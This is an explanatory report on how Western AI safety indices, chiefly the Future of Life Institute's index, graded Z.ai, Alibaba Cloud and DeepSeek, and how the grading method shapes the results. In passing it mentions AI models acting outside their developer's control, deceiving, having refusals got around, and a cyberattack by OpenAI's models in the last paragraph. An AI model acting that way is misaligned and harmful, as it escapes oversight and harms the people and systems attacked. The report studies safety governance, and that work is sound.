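# How Chinese AI developers scored in Western safety indices, and why

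## The indices and the Chinese companies they grade

Several organisations in the United States and Europe publish ratings of how AI companies handle the risks of their products. The main one is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, releases about twice a year. The institute gathers evidence on each company, and an outside panel of experts uses it to assign grades from A+ to F.

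The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- each and DeepSeek, also Chinese, an F. The highest grade was a C+, which went to the American company Anthropic. On the index's numerical scale, where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, Z.ai 0.88 (fifth of nine companies), Alibaba Cloud 0.87 (sixth) and DeepSeek 0.47 (eighth). The institute still listed this edition as its latest at the start of December 2026.

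The institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one. The failing grades support this, since one each went to an American company (xAI), a Chinese company and a European company (Mistral). But American companies took the top four places, and no Chinese developer scored above a D-. The Chinese companies' low marks could reflect what they do, how little they publish about it, or what the index counts as evidence of safety.

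### The Future of Life Institute and its six domains

The Future of Life Institute works on large-scale risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Its first index, in November 2024, covered six companies, and the July 2026 edition is the fourth. Max Tegmark, the institute's president and an MIT professor, told TIME magazine in 2025, in an article that Longterm Wiki reproduces, that he wanted people to see easily which companies act on their promises. The institute also hoped that repeated grading would push companies to improve, so most of the report cards include recommendations, which it presents as ways to raise a future score with relatively modest effort. It advises Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, in identical words, to publish a safety framework and a governance structure, do safety research instead of deferring to regulators, and set up a whistleblower policy.

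The institute that publishes the index has strong views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Tegmark as saying, when the July edition came out, "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff." Those views shape the criteria to some extent. One of the 37 indicators (the single criteria on which the institute collects evidence) records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. A whole domain covers existential risk, although the institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. Readers who think such risks are remote will want to discount that part of the grade. However, seven outside researchers and governance experts set the grades, not the institute. One of them, Yi Zeng,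 heads a safety institute in Beijing.

The indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) concerns the safety tests that a company actually carries out on its current models, or lets outsiders carry out.
- Current Harms (9 indicators) concerns how the models perform on public safety benchmarks, how well their safeguards hold, and the company's record on incidents, privacy and military use.
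- Safety Frameworks (4 indicators) concerns the company's published policy for severe risks.
- Existential Safety (4 indicators) concerns plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4 indicators) concerns whether the company's legal structure protects safety against the profit motive, and whether employees can report dangers without reprisal.
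- Information Sharing (10 indicators) concerns what the company discloses about its models, risks and incidents, which voluntary commitments it has joined, and how it lobbies on safety law.

### Transparency scores and framework ratings

Two other ratings cover some of the same topics. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, measures how much developers disclose about their large general-purpose models. Its 100 indicators range from the sources of the training data to the effects of a model once people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, including Chinese ones for the first time: DeepSeek, with 32 points out of 100, and Alibaba, with 26. The scores were for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation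 model developers* (2025). The researchers did not score Z.ai.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only companies' written policies for managing catastrophic risks. It checks each policy against 65 criteria. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains that 0% means a principle is absent from the policy and 100% means the company meets it in an exemplary way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the twelve policies that then existed and found scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which helps explain why even the best score is so low. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's categories for its own Safety Frameworks domain, but its panel does the scoring.

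A transparency score measures how much a developer discloses, while a safety grade requires someone to judge whether its conduct is good enough. A developer that publishes how much electricity it used to train a model earns credit for transparency, however large the figure. The same company can therefore rank quite differently on the two measures. Anthropic came first in the safety index but landed in the middle group of the 2025 transparency index, together with DeepSeek and Alibaba.

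In practice the two are hard to separate, because the safety panel works mostly from public documents. The institute admits it has difficulty telling poor disclosure from poor practice. A company that tests its models carefully and publishes nothing can look much like one that never tests. This problem affects nearly every domain in which the Chinese developers score badly.

### Four terms behind the grades

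A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer names severe risks, sets thresholds for them, and states what it will do when a model reaches one. If tests showed that a new model could guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent, a strict framework would require the developer to hold the model back until it had added filters against such requests and enough security to keep thieves from copying the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed internal and external oversight and conditions for halting development among their shared features.

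Stelling and colleagues describe the core of a good framework as a set of "if-then" pairs. If a measurable sign of danger passes a set threshold, a matching safeguard must reach a stated strength, and the company must stop work if it cannot meet that requirement. Real frameworks are usually vaguer, and companies can rewrite them. The July 2026 reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Those four still had published frameworks for the panel to grade, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had none.

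A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks, or act outside its developer's control. In a simple case, testers give the model access to a practice computer network with known security holes and count how many it can exploit without human help. Getting the model to show what it can do, which specialists call elicitation, is difficult. A model that refuses every alarming question looks harmless, but it may have dangerous capabilities that people can use if they find a way around the refusals. The leading companies therefore also test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse, and give them extra software tools.

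A developer reports the results in a system card, or model card, a document that accompanies the model and describes how the company tested it. A card might state that a model solved 30 out of 50 hacking exercises, that an outside laboratory repeated the test, and that the company then added a filter. Zvi's newsletter *AI #195*, from November 2026, mentions one that covers OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. System cards are among the institute's main sources of evidence, so a company that releases a model with only a table of coding and mathematics scores gives the panel very little to assess.

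A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download, run and modify them. A hospital could install such a model on its own servers and adapt it to medical records without asking the developer, and a fraudster could train the same model to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot recall either copy or monitor its use, so the safeguards built into the model at release matter more. Zico Kolter, co-founder of the testing company Gray Swan, says in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that anyone who hosts such a model needs to know that it behaves reasonably by default.

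Outsiders learn little from released weights about how a company made its model or what it tested. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than other developers, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models are among the most prominent, all scored in the bottom half.

### Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a Beijing company that develops the GLM models. It was the only one of the three Chinese companies to answer the institute's 2026 questionnaire. The institute rates it as more transparent than its Chinese peers and credits it with some safety research built into its products and some arrangements for responding to incidents.

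DeepSeek's models, which carry the company's name, include R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem step by step before it answers, and the later V4. In the July edition, the institute reported something favourable about both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud but found no progress to highlight at DeepSeek.

Alibaba Cloud, the Alibaba group's cloud-computing business, develops the Qwen models. According to the institute, the company divides safety work between a team attached to Qwen and Alibaba's general security team, and its models did better on safety benchmarks than reviewers had expected. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the July grade reflects models older than Qwen4 Max, which Zvi lists among the releases of November 2026.

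NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a report from the news agency AFP, notes that all three companies release open models. Mistral, the French company in last place, does too, and it told AFP that the index's framework does not suit its approach to developing models. These four companies are also the only ones of the nine without a published safety framework, so their rank alone cannot show whether the open weights or the missing policies lowered their scores more.

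### How the institute chooses companies

The institute looks mainly for companies that have released the most capable models available, or that once did and still invest heavily in new ones. For the July 2026 edition, it used the 11 April rankings from Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between the answers of competing models. It then considered each company's continued investment and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The stated criteria don't include the size of a company's business or user base.

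DeepSeek did not qualify by rank because it had no model in the top ten when the institute made its selection. The institute kept it for "one additional iteration" because of its sustained investment in research aimed at superintelligence, and DeepSeek released V4 after the selection cut-off. DeepSeek received an F, the only failing overall grade for a Chinese company. Had the institute applied the ranking strictly, the index would have included only two Chinese companies, both with a D- and both ahead of xAI and Mistral.

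The index omits several large Chinese developers, though the institute plans to broaden its coverage. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of nine leading Chinese AI companies. The review included the three companies in the index and six that the index does not grade: ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun.

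The SemiAnalysis count gives some idea of how those six might score. The nine companies released 857 models between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and the researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, though the companies may have run other tests privately. The six ungraded developers can account for at most those 31 models. Unless one of the six released most of them, adding the six to the index would probably not have raised the Chinese average by much, at least in the domains that depend on published tests.

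## How the grades are calculated and what the Chinese companies received

Reviewers give each company a letter grade in each of six domains. The institute averages these grades across reviewers, then across domains, and converts the result back into a letter. In July 2026, Z.ai received a D- with a published score of 0.88, although averaging the six domain grades on its report card gives 0.57, which would be a fail.

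### From the evidence to a domain grade

The Future of Life Institute emailed a questionnaire to the nine companies on 20 April 2026 and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. It arranged the evidence in grading sheets, one for each domain, and shared them with the panel the same day. In each sheet, the institute explains what each indicator covers and why it matters, lists any related provisions of European and American law, and sets out its findings on each company. The sheets also summarise the Chinese rules on each subject, so that reviewers can judge the Chinese companies within the legal system they work under.

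Some companies' entries contain far more detail than others. The first indicator in Risk Assessment covers dangerous-capability evaluations. In the part of its table on biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's entry describes five kinds of test on Claude Opus 4.7, gives the reasons for the company's conclusions, and cites the system card pages where they appear. Z.ai's entry contains only two remarks, that the company released the same version of GLM-5 it had tested and that it gave no details of the tests. The entries for DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba Cloud's Qwen 3.5 Max read "Not Mentioned".

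The institute assigned the seven panel members domains that suited their expertise, so not every member graded every domain. Reviewers give each company one letter grade per domain and can add a short justification. The institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators, so two reviewers who agree on the facts can still give different grades. In Risk Assessment, for example, one reviewer might give the most weight to the tests a company runs itself, while another might lower its grade for keeping outside testers away.

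The sheets include a grading scale with absolute standards, so all nine companies could in principle receive an A. The institute wants the same expectations to apply whatever a company's size or location. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), it considered giving an extra third of a point to companies with far fewer staff or much weaker models, but decided against it for simplicity.

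The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts weigh the indicators as they see fit and keeping the grading consistent. It keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't look up whether all of the reviewers failed Z.ai in Risk Assessment or only some did. The published numbers give some clues to readers who know how the institute converts them into letter grades.

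### Why an F can be worth more than zero

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) converts letter grades into numbers on the American grade-point scale. It abbreviates the scale, listing an A+ as 4.3, an A as 4.0, an A- as 3.7, a B+ as 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. The usual values for a D+, D and D- are 1.3, 1.0 and 0.7. On those values, the difference between a D- and an F is 0.7 points, roughly twice as much as any other step.

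A domain score is the plain average of the reviewers' grades, and it rarely lands exactly on one of these values. The institute appears to deal with this by rounding down. In December 2025, Alibaba Cloud's 0.98 earned a D- and DeepSeek's 1.02 a D. A score of 0.65 meant an F for xAI in July 2026, while 0.75 had been enough for a D- in 2024. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C between the last two editions because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28. (At one point the text of the July report calls 2.28 a C+, but the scorecard and the institute's website both give a C.)

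The domain grades follow the same pattern. The 2024 report also gives decimal scores for individual domains. OpenAI scored 1.68 in Current Harms, just short of the 1.7 needed for a C-, and received a D+. In Safety Frameworks, OpenAI received a D- for a score of 0.90, and Zhipu received an F for 0.35.

So a letter gives only the lowest score a company can have had. For most letters this hardly matters, because the next one up is 0.3 or 0.4 away, but an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7. If six of seven reviewers give a company a D- in one domain and the seventh gives it an F, the average is 0.6 and the published grade is an F, although only one reviewer failed the company.

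If the July 2026 scores were rounded to the nearest letter grade, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would each have a D instead of a D-, DeepSeek and xAI would each have a D- instead of an F, and Mistral would be the only company to fail. The institute's observation that one company failed in each of the United States, China and Europe therefore depends partly on how the scores are rounded. The underlying scores are a better guide than the letters, especially near the bottom of the table.

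### How Z.ai's six letters become 0.88

In July 2026, Z.ai received a C- in Current Harms, a D in Information Sharing, a D- in Safety Frameworks and an F in each of the other three domains. Those letters are worth 1.7, 1.0, 0.7 and three zeros, which average 0.57. Z.ai's final score was higher, at 0.88, because the Future of Life Institute averages the domain scores before it rounds them. The six unrounded scores added up to about 5.3, which is 1.9 points more than the total for the letters.

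The three passing grades can account for at most 0.9 points of this, because a C- covers scores from 1.7 to just under 2.0, and the D and the D- each cover a range of 0.3. At least one full point must come from the three domains that Z.ai failed, so its scores there averaged between a third of a point and 0.6.

Since an F is worth nothing, Z.ai's failing grades in Risk Assessment, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability cannot all have been unanimous. A domain score would reach a third of a point if nearly half of the reviewers gave a D-, or a third gave a D, and the rest gave an F. DeepSeek's letter grades also understate its score, averaging 0.23, about half of its published 0.47.

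Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai received the same grades in five domains, but in Governance and Accountability Alibaba Cloud got a D- and Z.ai got an F. Alibaba Cloud's letter grades therefore average 0.68, compared with 0.57 for Z.ai. Yet its published score of 0.87 was 0.01 lower than Z.ai's, which put it one place below Z.ai in the ranking. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one of them changed a company's grade from a D- to an F, the company's overall score would fall by about 0.02. The order of the two companies means very little, because the gap between them is smaller than that.

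The method also gives every domain the same weight, however many indicators it has. Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability have four indicators each, so they contain 12 of the 37 indicators, about a third, but determine half of the overall grade. In these three domains, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got nothing better than a D-, and DeepSeek got only Fs.

If each domain were weighted by its number of indicators instead of equally, Z.ai's average, calculated from the letter grades alone, would rise from 0.57 to 0.76. Anthropic's would also rise, from 2.55 to 2.68, so the gap between them would shrink only from 1.98 to 1.92. Equal weighting lowers the Chinese companies' scores somewhat but explains little of their gap with the top scorer.

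### Grades in the four editions

The table gives the grades of every Chinese company in each edition and, for comparison, those of Anthropic, which came first every time. The 2024 grades come from the original summary, which the Future of Life Institute published on 11 December 2024, two weeks after it stopped collecting evidence. Z.ai appears as Zhipu in the first two editions.

| Edition | Company | Overall grade and score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance and Accountability | Information Sharing |
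|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ | B- | D+ | D+ | C+ | D+ |
| December 2024 | Zhipu | D (1.11) | D+ | D+ | F | F | D | C |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | B- | C | D | A- | A- |
| July 2025 | Zhipu | F (0.62) | F | D | F | F | D+ | D |
| July 2025 | DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F | D- | F | F | D+ | F |
| December 2025 | Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | B | C+ | C+ | D | B- | A- |
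| December 2025 | Z.ai | D (1.12) | D+ | D | D- | F | D | C- |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek | D (1.02) | D | D+ | F | F | D | C- |
| December 2025 | Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D | D+ | F | F | D+ | D+ |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| July 2026 | Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| July 2026 | Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |

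No Chinese company has received an overall grade above a D. Zhipu came closest to the leaders in the first edition, when it scored 1.11 and placed fourth out of six, ahead of xAI and Meta. In July 2025 both Chinese companies failed and finished in the last two places. By December 2025 Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek all had passing grades, but their scores then fell. Z.ai went from 1.12 to 0.88, Alibaba Cloud from 0.98 to 0.87, and DeepSeek from 1.02 to 0.47.

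Whether the Chinese companies are improving depends on the starting date. Z.ai and DeepSeek both scored lower in July 2026 than half a year earlier, but higher than in July 2025, by 0.26 and 0.10 points respectively. The letter grades can also mislead about the size of a change, since Alibaba Cloud lost 0.11 points and kept its D-, while OpenAI lost 0.03 and dropped a letter.

DeepSeek's record is the hardest to explain by its conduct alone. Its Risk Assessment grade rose from F to D and fell back to F within a year, while its Information Sharing grade went from F to C- and then to D-. The company could have become more open and then less open in that time, but other things also changed between editions.

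### Comparing one edition with another

The Future of Life Institute keeps its indicators "largely stable" across editions so that readers can follow each company over time, though this is less true of the whole series than of the last two editions. The first edition had 42 indicators, including ones on carbon offsets and the company's mission statement. The second had 33, the third 35 and the fourth 37.

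The last domain in the table changed the most. In 2024 it was called Transparency and Communication, and the institute deducted one grade step from companies that chose not to engage with its questionnaire. Zhipu engaged and received a C, still the best grade any Chinese company has received in any domain. Anthropic got a D+. In the next edition, seven months later, Anthropic got an A- and Zhipu a D. Companies rarely change that much in seven months, so a good part of the reversal probably comes from the new criteria. In the December 2025 edition, the domain grew from six indicators to ten, and DeepSeek's grade rose from an F to a C-.

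New indicators explain much less of the decline between December 2025 and July 2026. The institute added only two, on safety incidents and military use, both in the Current Harms domain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud improved in that domain but lost points in Risk Assessment, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing, where the list of indicators stayed the same. DeepSeek's grade in Current Harms fell from a D+ to a D-, and the new indicators may have contributed to that. However, the institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed military use only in Anthropic's case.

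The panel also changed, from seven members in 2024 to six in July 2025, eight in December 2025 and seven in July 2026. Only David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell served on both the first panel and the latest one. Between the last two editions, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left and Robert Trager joined.

The two departures alone probably do not explain Z.ai's fall from a D+ to an F in Risk Assessment. Suppose that every panel member graded this domain in both editions, and that the six who stayed gave Z.ai the same grades both times. The two who left would then need to have given it an average of more than 2.75 in December, close to the 3.0 (a B) that the whole panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI. That seems unlikely, which suggests that at least some of the remaining reviewers lowered their grades.

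DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud started from a D, so the two departing reviewers would have had to give them an average of only about 1.6, between a D+ and a C-, for turnover alone to explain their drop to an F. That makes the explanation more plausible for these two companies. If fewer people graded the domain, each arrival or departure could have affected the grades more, including Z.ai's.

Reviewers who stayed on the panel had good reasons to reconsider, because they were assessing different models. Risk Assessment covers a company's current flagship, so much of the evidence has to be gathered again when the company replaces that model. The December edition used evidence up to 8 November 2025, and the July sheets cover GLM-5, Qwen 3.5 Max and DeepSeek V4. A company that tests its new model the same way as the old one but publishes less about it can expect a lower grade. It may also get a lower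 grade for publishing the same amount, if reviewers think a more capable model calls for more testing.

Reviewers also have to decide how to treat missing evidence. In Governance and Accountability, Z.ai and DeepSeek both went from a D to an F on the same four indicators. The July panel disagreed about companies with so little on record, with some reviewers finding "not much to evaluate" and others noting that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. A company's grade can change between editions if the balance between those two views shifts, even without new information about the company.

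The July panel does not seem to have been much stricter overall. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lost 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07 points, and Meta gained 0.22. In Risk Assessment, however, six of the eight companies that appeared in both editions received a lower letter grade, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which both fell from a B to a C+. The three Chinese companies' failing grades in that domain were part of this wider drop. This points more to tougher expectations for testing, or to a new generation of models that companies documented less well, than to anything specific to China.

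Some of the changes in the grades probably reflect what the companies did. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited Z.ai with allowing outside evaluators to publish their safety results without censorship. It also noted that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about the risks of advanced AI and that the company had helped set standards for them. These actions may well have helped both companies' grades at the time. In July, DeepSeek scored lower in all four domains where it had held a passing grade. A decline that broad is harder to attribute to one changed criterion or one new reviewer, though it could still reflect a decline in disclosure rather than in safety work.

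Comparisons within a single edition are more reliable, because the same panel graded all the companies on the same indicators at the same time. Across editions, the most reliable results are the ones that never changed. All nine of the Chinese companies' report cards in the table have an F in Existential Safety. In Safety Frameworks, six have an F and three have a D-. The indicators, the panel and the models all changed over those 19 months, so a single edition's method can't explain grades that low.

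## Missing safety frameworks and Zhipu's Seoul commitment

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have never scored above a D- in Safety Frameworks, because none of them has published a safety framework to grade. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- and DeepSeek an F.

In May 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by early 2025, but it missed the deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not join that pledge.

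### What a framework has to contain

The domain's four indicators are SaferAI's categories, which Stelling and colleagues split into 65 criteria. The institute's grading sheet has only 13 headings, and under each the institute summarises what the companies' documents contain.

Risk Identification concerns how a company works out what could go wrong. A good framework lists the known dangers, explains how the company looks for unknown ones, and traces how a disaster could unfold, which is called threat modelling. Meta, for example, holds workshops with experts to find new threats. It concentrates on outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, possible only with general-purpose AI, and impossible to remedy. xAI names two broad risks, malicious use and loss of control, but describes threat modelling only for biological and chemical weapons.

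Risk Analysis and Evaluation covers what level of risk a company considers unacceptable and how it would detect that risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One of Anthropic's two frameworks sets a much lower limit of more than 50 deaths from a single incident or $1 billion in damage. Companies then have to translate these limits into thresholds they can test a model against, and state which safeguard applies when a model crosses one. Even the leading companies do this poorly, because most of their thresholds are qualitative.

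Under Risk Treatment, the panel looks at how the company controls access to the model and prevents misuse after release, what evidence it has that these safeguards work, and whether it keeps checking them. Google DeepMind's framework recommends stronger protection against theft for a model that could automate AI research than for one that could help with a cyberattack.

Six of the 13 headings fall under Risk Governance. They cover who decides on a release, who advises, who audits, who oversees the process, whether staff can raise concerns, and what the company tells the public. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership can reject them, and a board committee can reverse leadership's decision. Anthropic has promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures.

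xAI's framework names neither a decision-maker nor an auditor, and it received a D. According to the grading scale, a C requires at least a basic framework that outlines risks and safeguards, and an F means that a company has no credible framework.

SaferAI also rates only published policies, so it has nothing to assess at the three Chinese companies.

### What Zhipu signed in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the UK government announced that it and South Korea had secured safety commitments from 16 AI companies. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, described Zhipu as third by market share among Chinese companies that sell language models to businesses, and considered the absence of the other Chinese developers a substantial limitation of the agreement.

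The Seoul commitments, reproduced in the forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, required each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, in France. That summit took place in Paris in February 2025, so Zhipu had almost nine months to publish its framework.

The signatories also agreed on much of what the framework would contain. They would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk was intolerable, make sure they could test whether a model had crossed one, and explain how they would keep the risk below it. If they could not keep the risk below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model. They would give staff clear responsibilities and enough resources, and tell the public what part outsiders played in assessing the risks.

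These promises closely match the four indicators. If Zhipu had kept them, the panel would have had a document to grade on most of what it looks for, although the grade would still have depended on the document's quality.

Two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later, probably just before the deadline. The Carnegie Endowment still counted only Zhipu in January 2025, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows a single update, on 7 February 2025, which added new signatories. If MiniMax and 01.AI were among them, they had only days to write a framework, so little can be inferred from their failure to publish one in time.

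A March 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from a month after the summit, lists eleven companies with a framework, though xAI's was still a draft. None of the eleven was Chinese. METR listed seven signatories without a framework: Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral, NVIDIA, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

The French company Mistral, which signed on the same day as Zhipu, also missed the deadline and had no framework in the July 2026 index. But most non-Chinese signatories met the deadline, while none of the three Chinese signatories did.

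When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, Z.ai was almost 16 months late in publishing a safety framework. The institute had reported in December 2025 that the company was developing a plan for existential risk. Such a plan could contain much of what belongs in a safety framework, but the institute's main recommendation to Z.ai in July was still to publish a full one. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, so the signatories can do little more than criticise a company that ignores them.

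### How two companies earned a D- without a framework

On a literal reading of the grading scale, a company without a framework should get an F. The institute explains that companies without one gained points only for signing safety commitments, except Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which gained a little more for their dedicated safety teams.

One reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". The grading sheet may have encouraged this view, because the institute notes beside most of the passages it quotes from the commitments that they are "just for reference" and that the companies have not published frameworks of their own.

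Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, while DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. Signed commitments cannot explain the difference, because DeepSeek signed the same Chinese industry commitments as Z.ai and Alibaba, and Mistral signed the ones in Seoul. The companies' safety teams are a more likely explanation. Z.ai's entry lists a Safety Center with at least ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into answering harmful requests.

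That is weak evidence for a grade on severe risks. A team that blocks such tricks is useful, but its existence doesn't show what Z.ai would do if a model turned out to be able to help someone build a biological weapon.

The sheet has no entry for Alibaba's team under this heading, so reviewers may have relied on what they had learned elsewhere about the company's Qwen and general security teams. DeepSeek's entry is also empty. It may well employ people who do similar work, but it did not answer the institute's questionnaire, which asks about safety teams. The difference between Z.ai's D- and DeepSeek's F could therefore be due to a single questionnaire answer.

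The Seoul commitments seem to have earned Z.ai very little credit in the Safety Frameworks domain. In the sheet, the institute lists them only for Mistral. For Z.ai, it lists the Chinese commitments, as it does for Alibaba and DeepSeek. Z.ai could receive credit for the Seoul commitments under Information Sharing, which has a separate indicator for them. A strict reviewer might instead have marked Z.ai down for breaking a promise that Alibaba and DeepSeek never made, but the institute's summary of the reviewers' comments on Safety Frameworks does not mention this argument.

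Changes in these grades need the same caution. Zhipu rose from an F in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) to a D- in December, and Alibaba did the same by July, though neither had published a framework. The grades probably rose because reviewers had new evidence about the companies' teams or were more willing to give partial credit.

xAI's D suggests that a weak framework would gain the Chinese companies only about one more step. A framework good enough for a C, which is what Google DeepMind received, would raise Z.ai's overall score by about 0.2.

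### Chinese substitutes for a company framework

The closest Chinese equivalent of the Seoul commitments is a set of seven commitments from the AI Industry Alliance of China. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the country's industry ministry, published them in 2024. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all signed. The commitments range from testing models and protecting training data to improving the public's understanding of AI.

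The institute found relevant passages for seven of its 13 headings in the Chinese commitments and for seven in the Seoul commitments. Six of those headings are the same. Only the Seoul text covers how companies should turn their risk limits into something they can test. Only the Chinese text has an entry under threat modelling, but the passage is about testing companies' computer infrastructure for security holes, not working out how a criminal might use the model.

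The missing thresholds matter most, because a company could follow every passage the institute quotes and never have to hold a model back. The commitments ask companies to assess the abuse of AI "in frontier fields", which could include biological or cyber weapons, but the quoted passages do not name those dangers.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, have written a framework much closer to Western ones. The laboratory applied it to existing models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the analysis in version 1.5 of the report.

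The Shanghai framework has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk the framework treats as intolerable. The table compares the framework with the two sets of commitments.

| Indicator | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments | Shanghai framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Identification | Identify and assess severe risks | Test reliability in fields such as healthcare and finance, and assess abuse in "frontier fields" | Covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and deception by AI |
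| Risk Analysis and Evaluation | Set thresholds that the company can test | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" | Sets yellow and red lines |
| Risk Treatment | Keep risks below the thresholds or do not develop or deploy the model | Encrypt data, monitor infrastructure and adopt safeguards for open-source projects | Add safeguards past a yellow line and suspend development or deployment past a red one |
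| Risk Governance | Assign roles and resources, and explain how outsiders take part | Appoint a leader for safety, set up specialised teams and disclose safety measures | Cannot show who decides at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek |

On the first two indicators, the Shanghai framework would probably score much higher than the industry commitments because it names specific severe risks and sets limits for them. It also pairs a warning sign with a required response, which the institute looks for under Risk Analysis and Evaluation.

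But the index grades companies on their own policies, and the institute's sheet does not list the Shanghai framework for any of the three. Unless Alibaba adopts it, outsiders cannot tell who at the company would have to stop a release, or whether anyone could overrule that person.

Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models and has written a safety framework, so Chinese developers can produce one. The three companies could adapt it. Government guidance, such as the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, does not make up for the missing frameworks because it is not a company's own policy.

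### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai does not appear to have published a framework since the index's cut-off in June 2026, though in August it did something that a framework might have required. For Alibaba and DeepSeek, the latest evidence is the institute's own check.

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it held back the weights for two weeks while security partners helped evaluate the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Inc. Russia reports that no Chinese developer had previously cited safety as the reason for delaying a release. The company also added a system that blocks high-risk requests, and it limited the most sensitive hacking abilities to verified users.

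Zhipu had reason to be careful. It claimed that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software vulnerabilities, although GLM-5.3 scored lower than Mythos on ExploitBench, which measures offensive ability.

These steps would count as Risk Treatment if Z.ai had written them into a policy. Neither article mentions a threshold set in advance that triggered the delay, or who could have extended it if the evaluation had gone badly. Z.ai could handle its next model completely differently without breaking any published rule. The request filter and access limits also no longer apply once someone runs the released weights on their own computers.

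Z.ai's leaders see openness as a form of safety. Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies* describes a July 2026 staff memo in which the founder, Tang Jie, wrote that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight. The company similarly argued in August that if a few hold the most powerful weapon, everyone should have access to the best defence. It pointed out that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to analyse a cyberattack by OpenAI's models.

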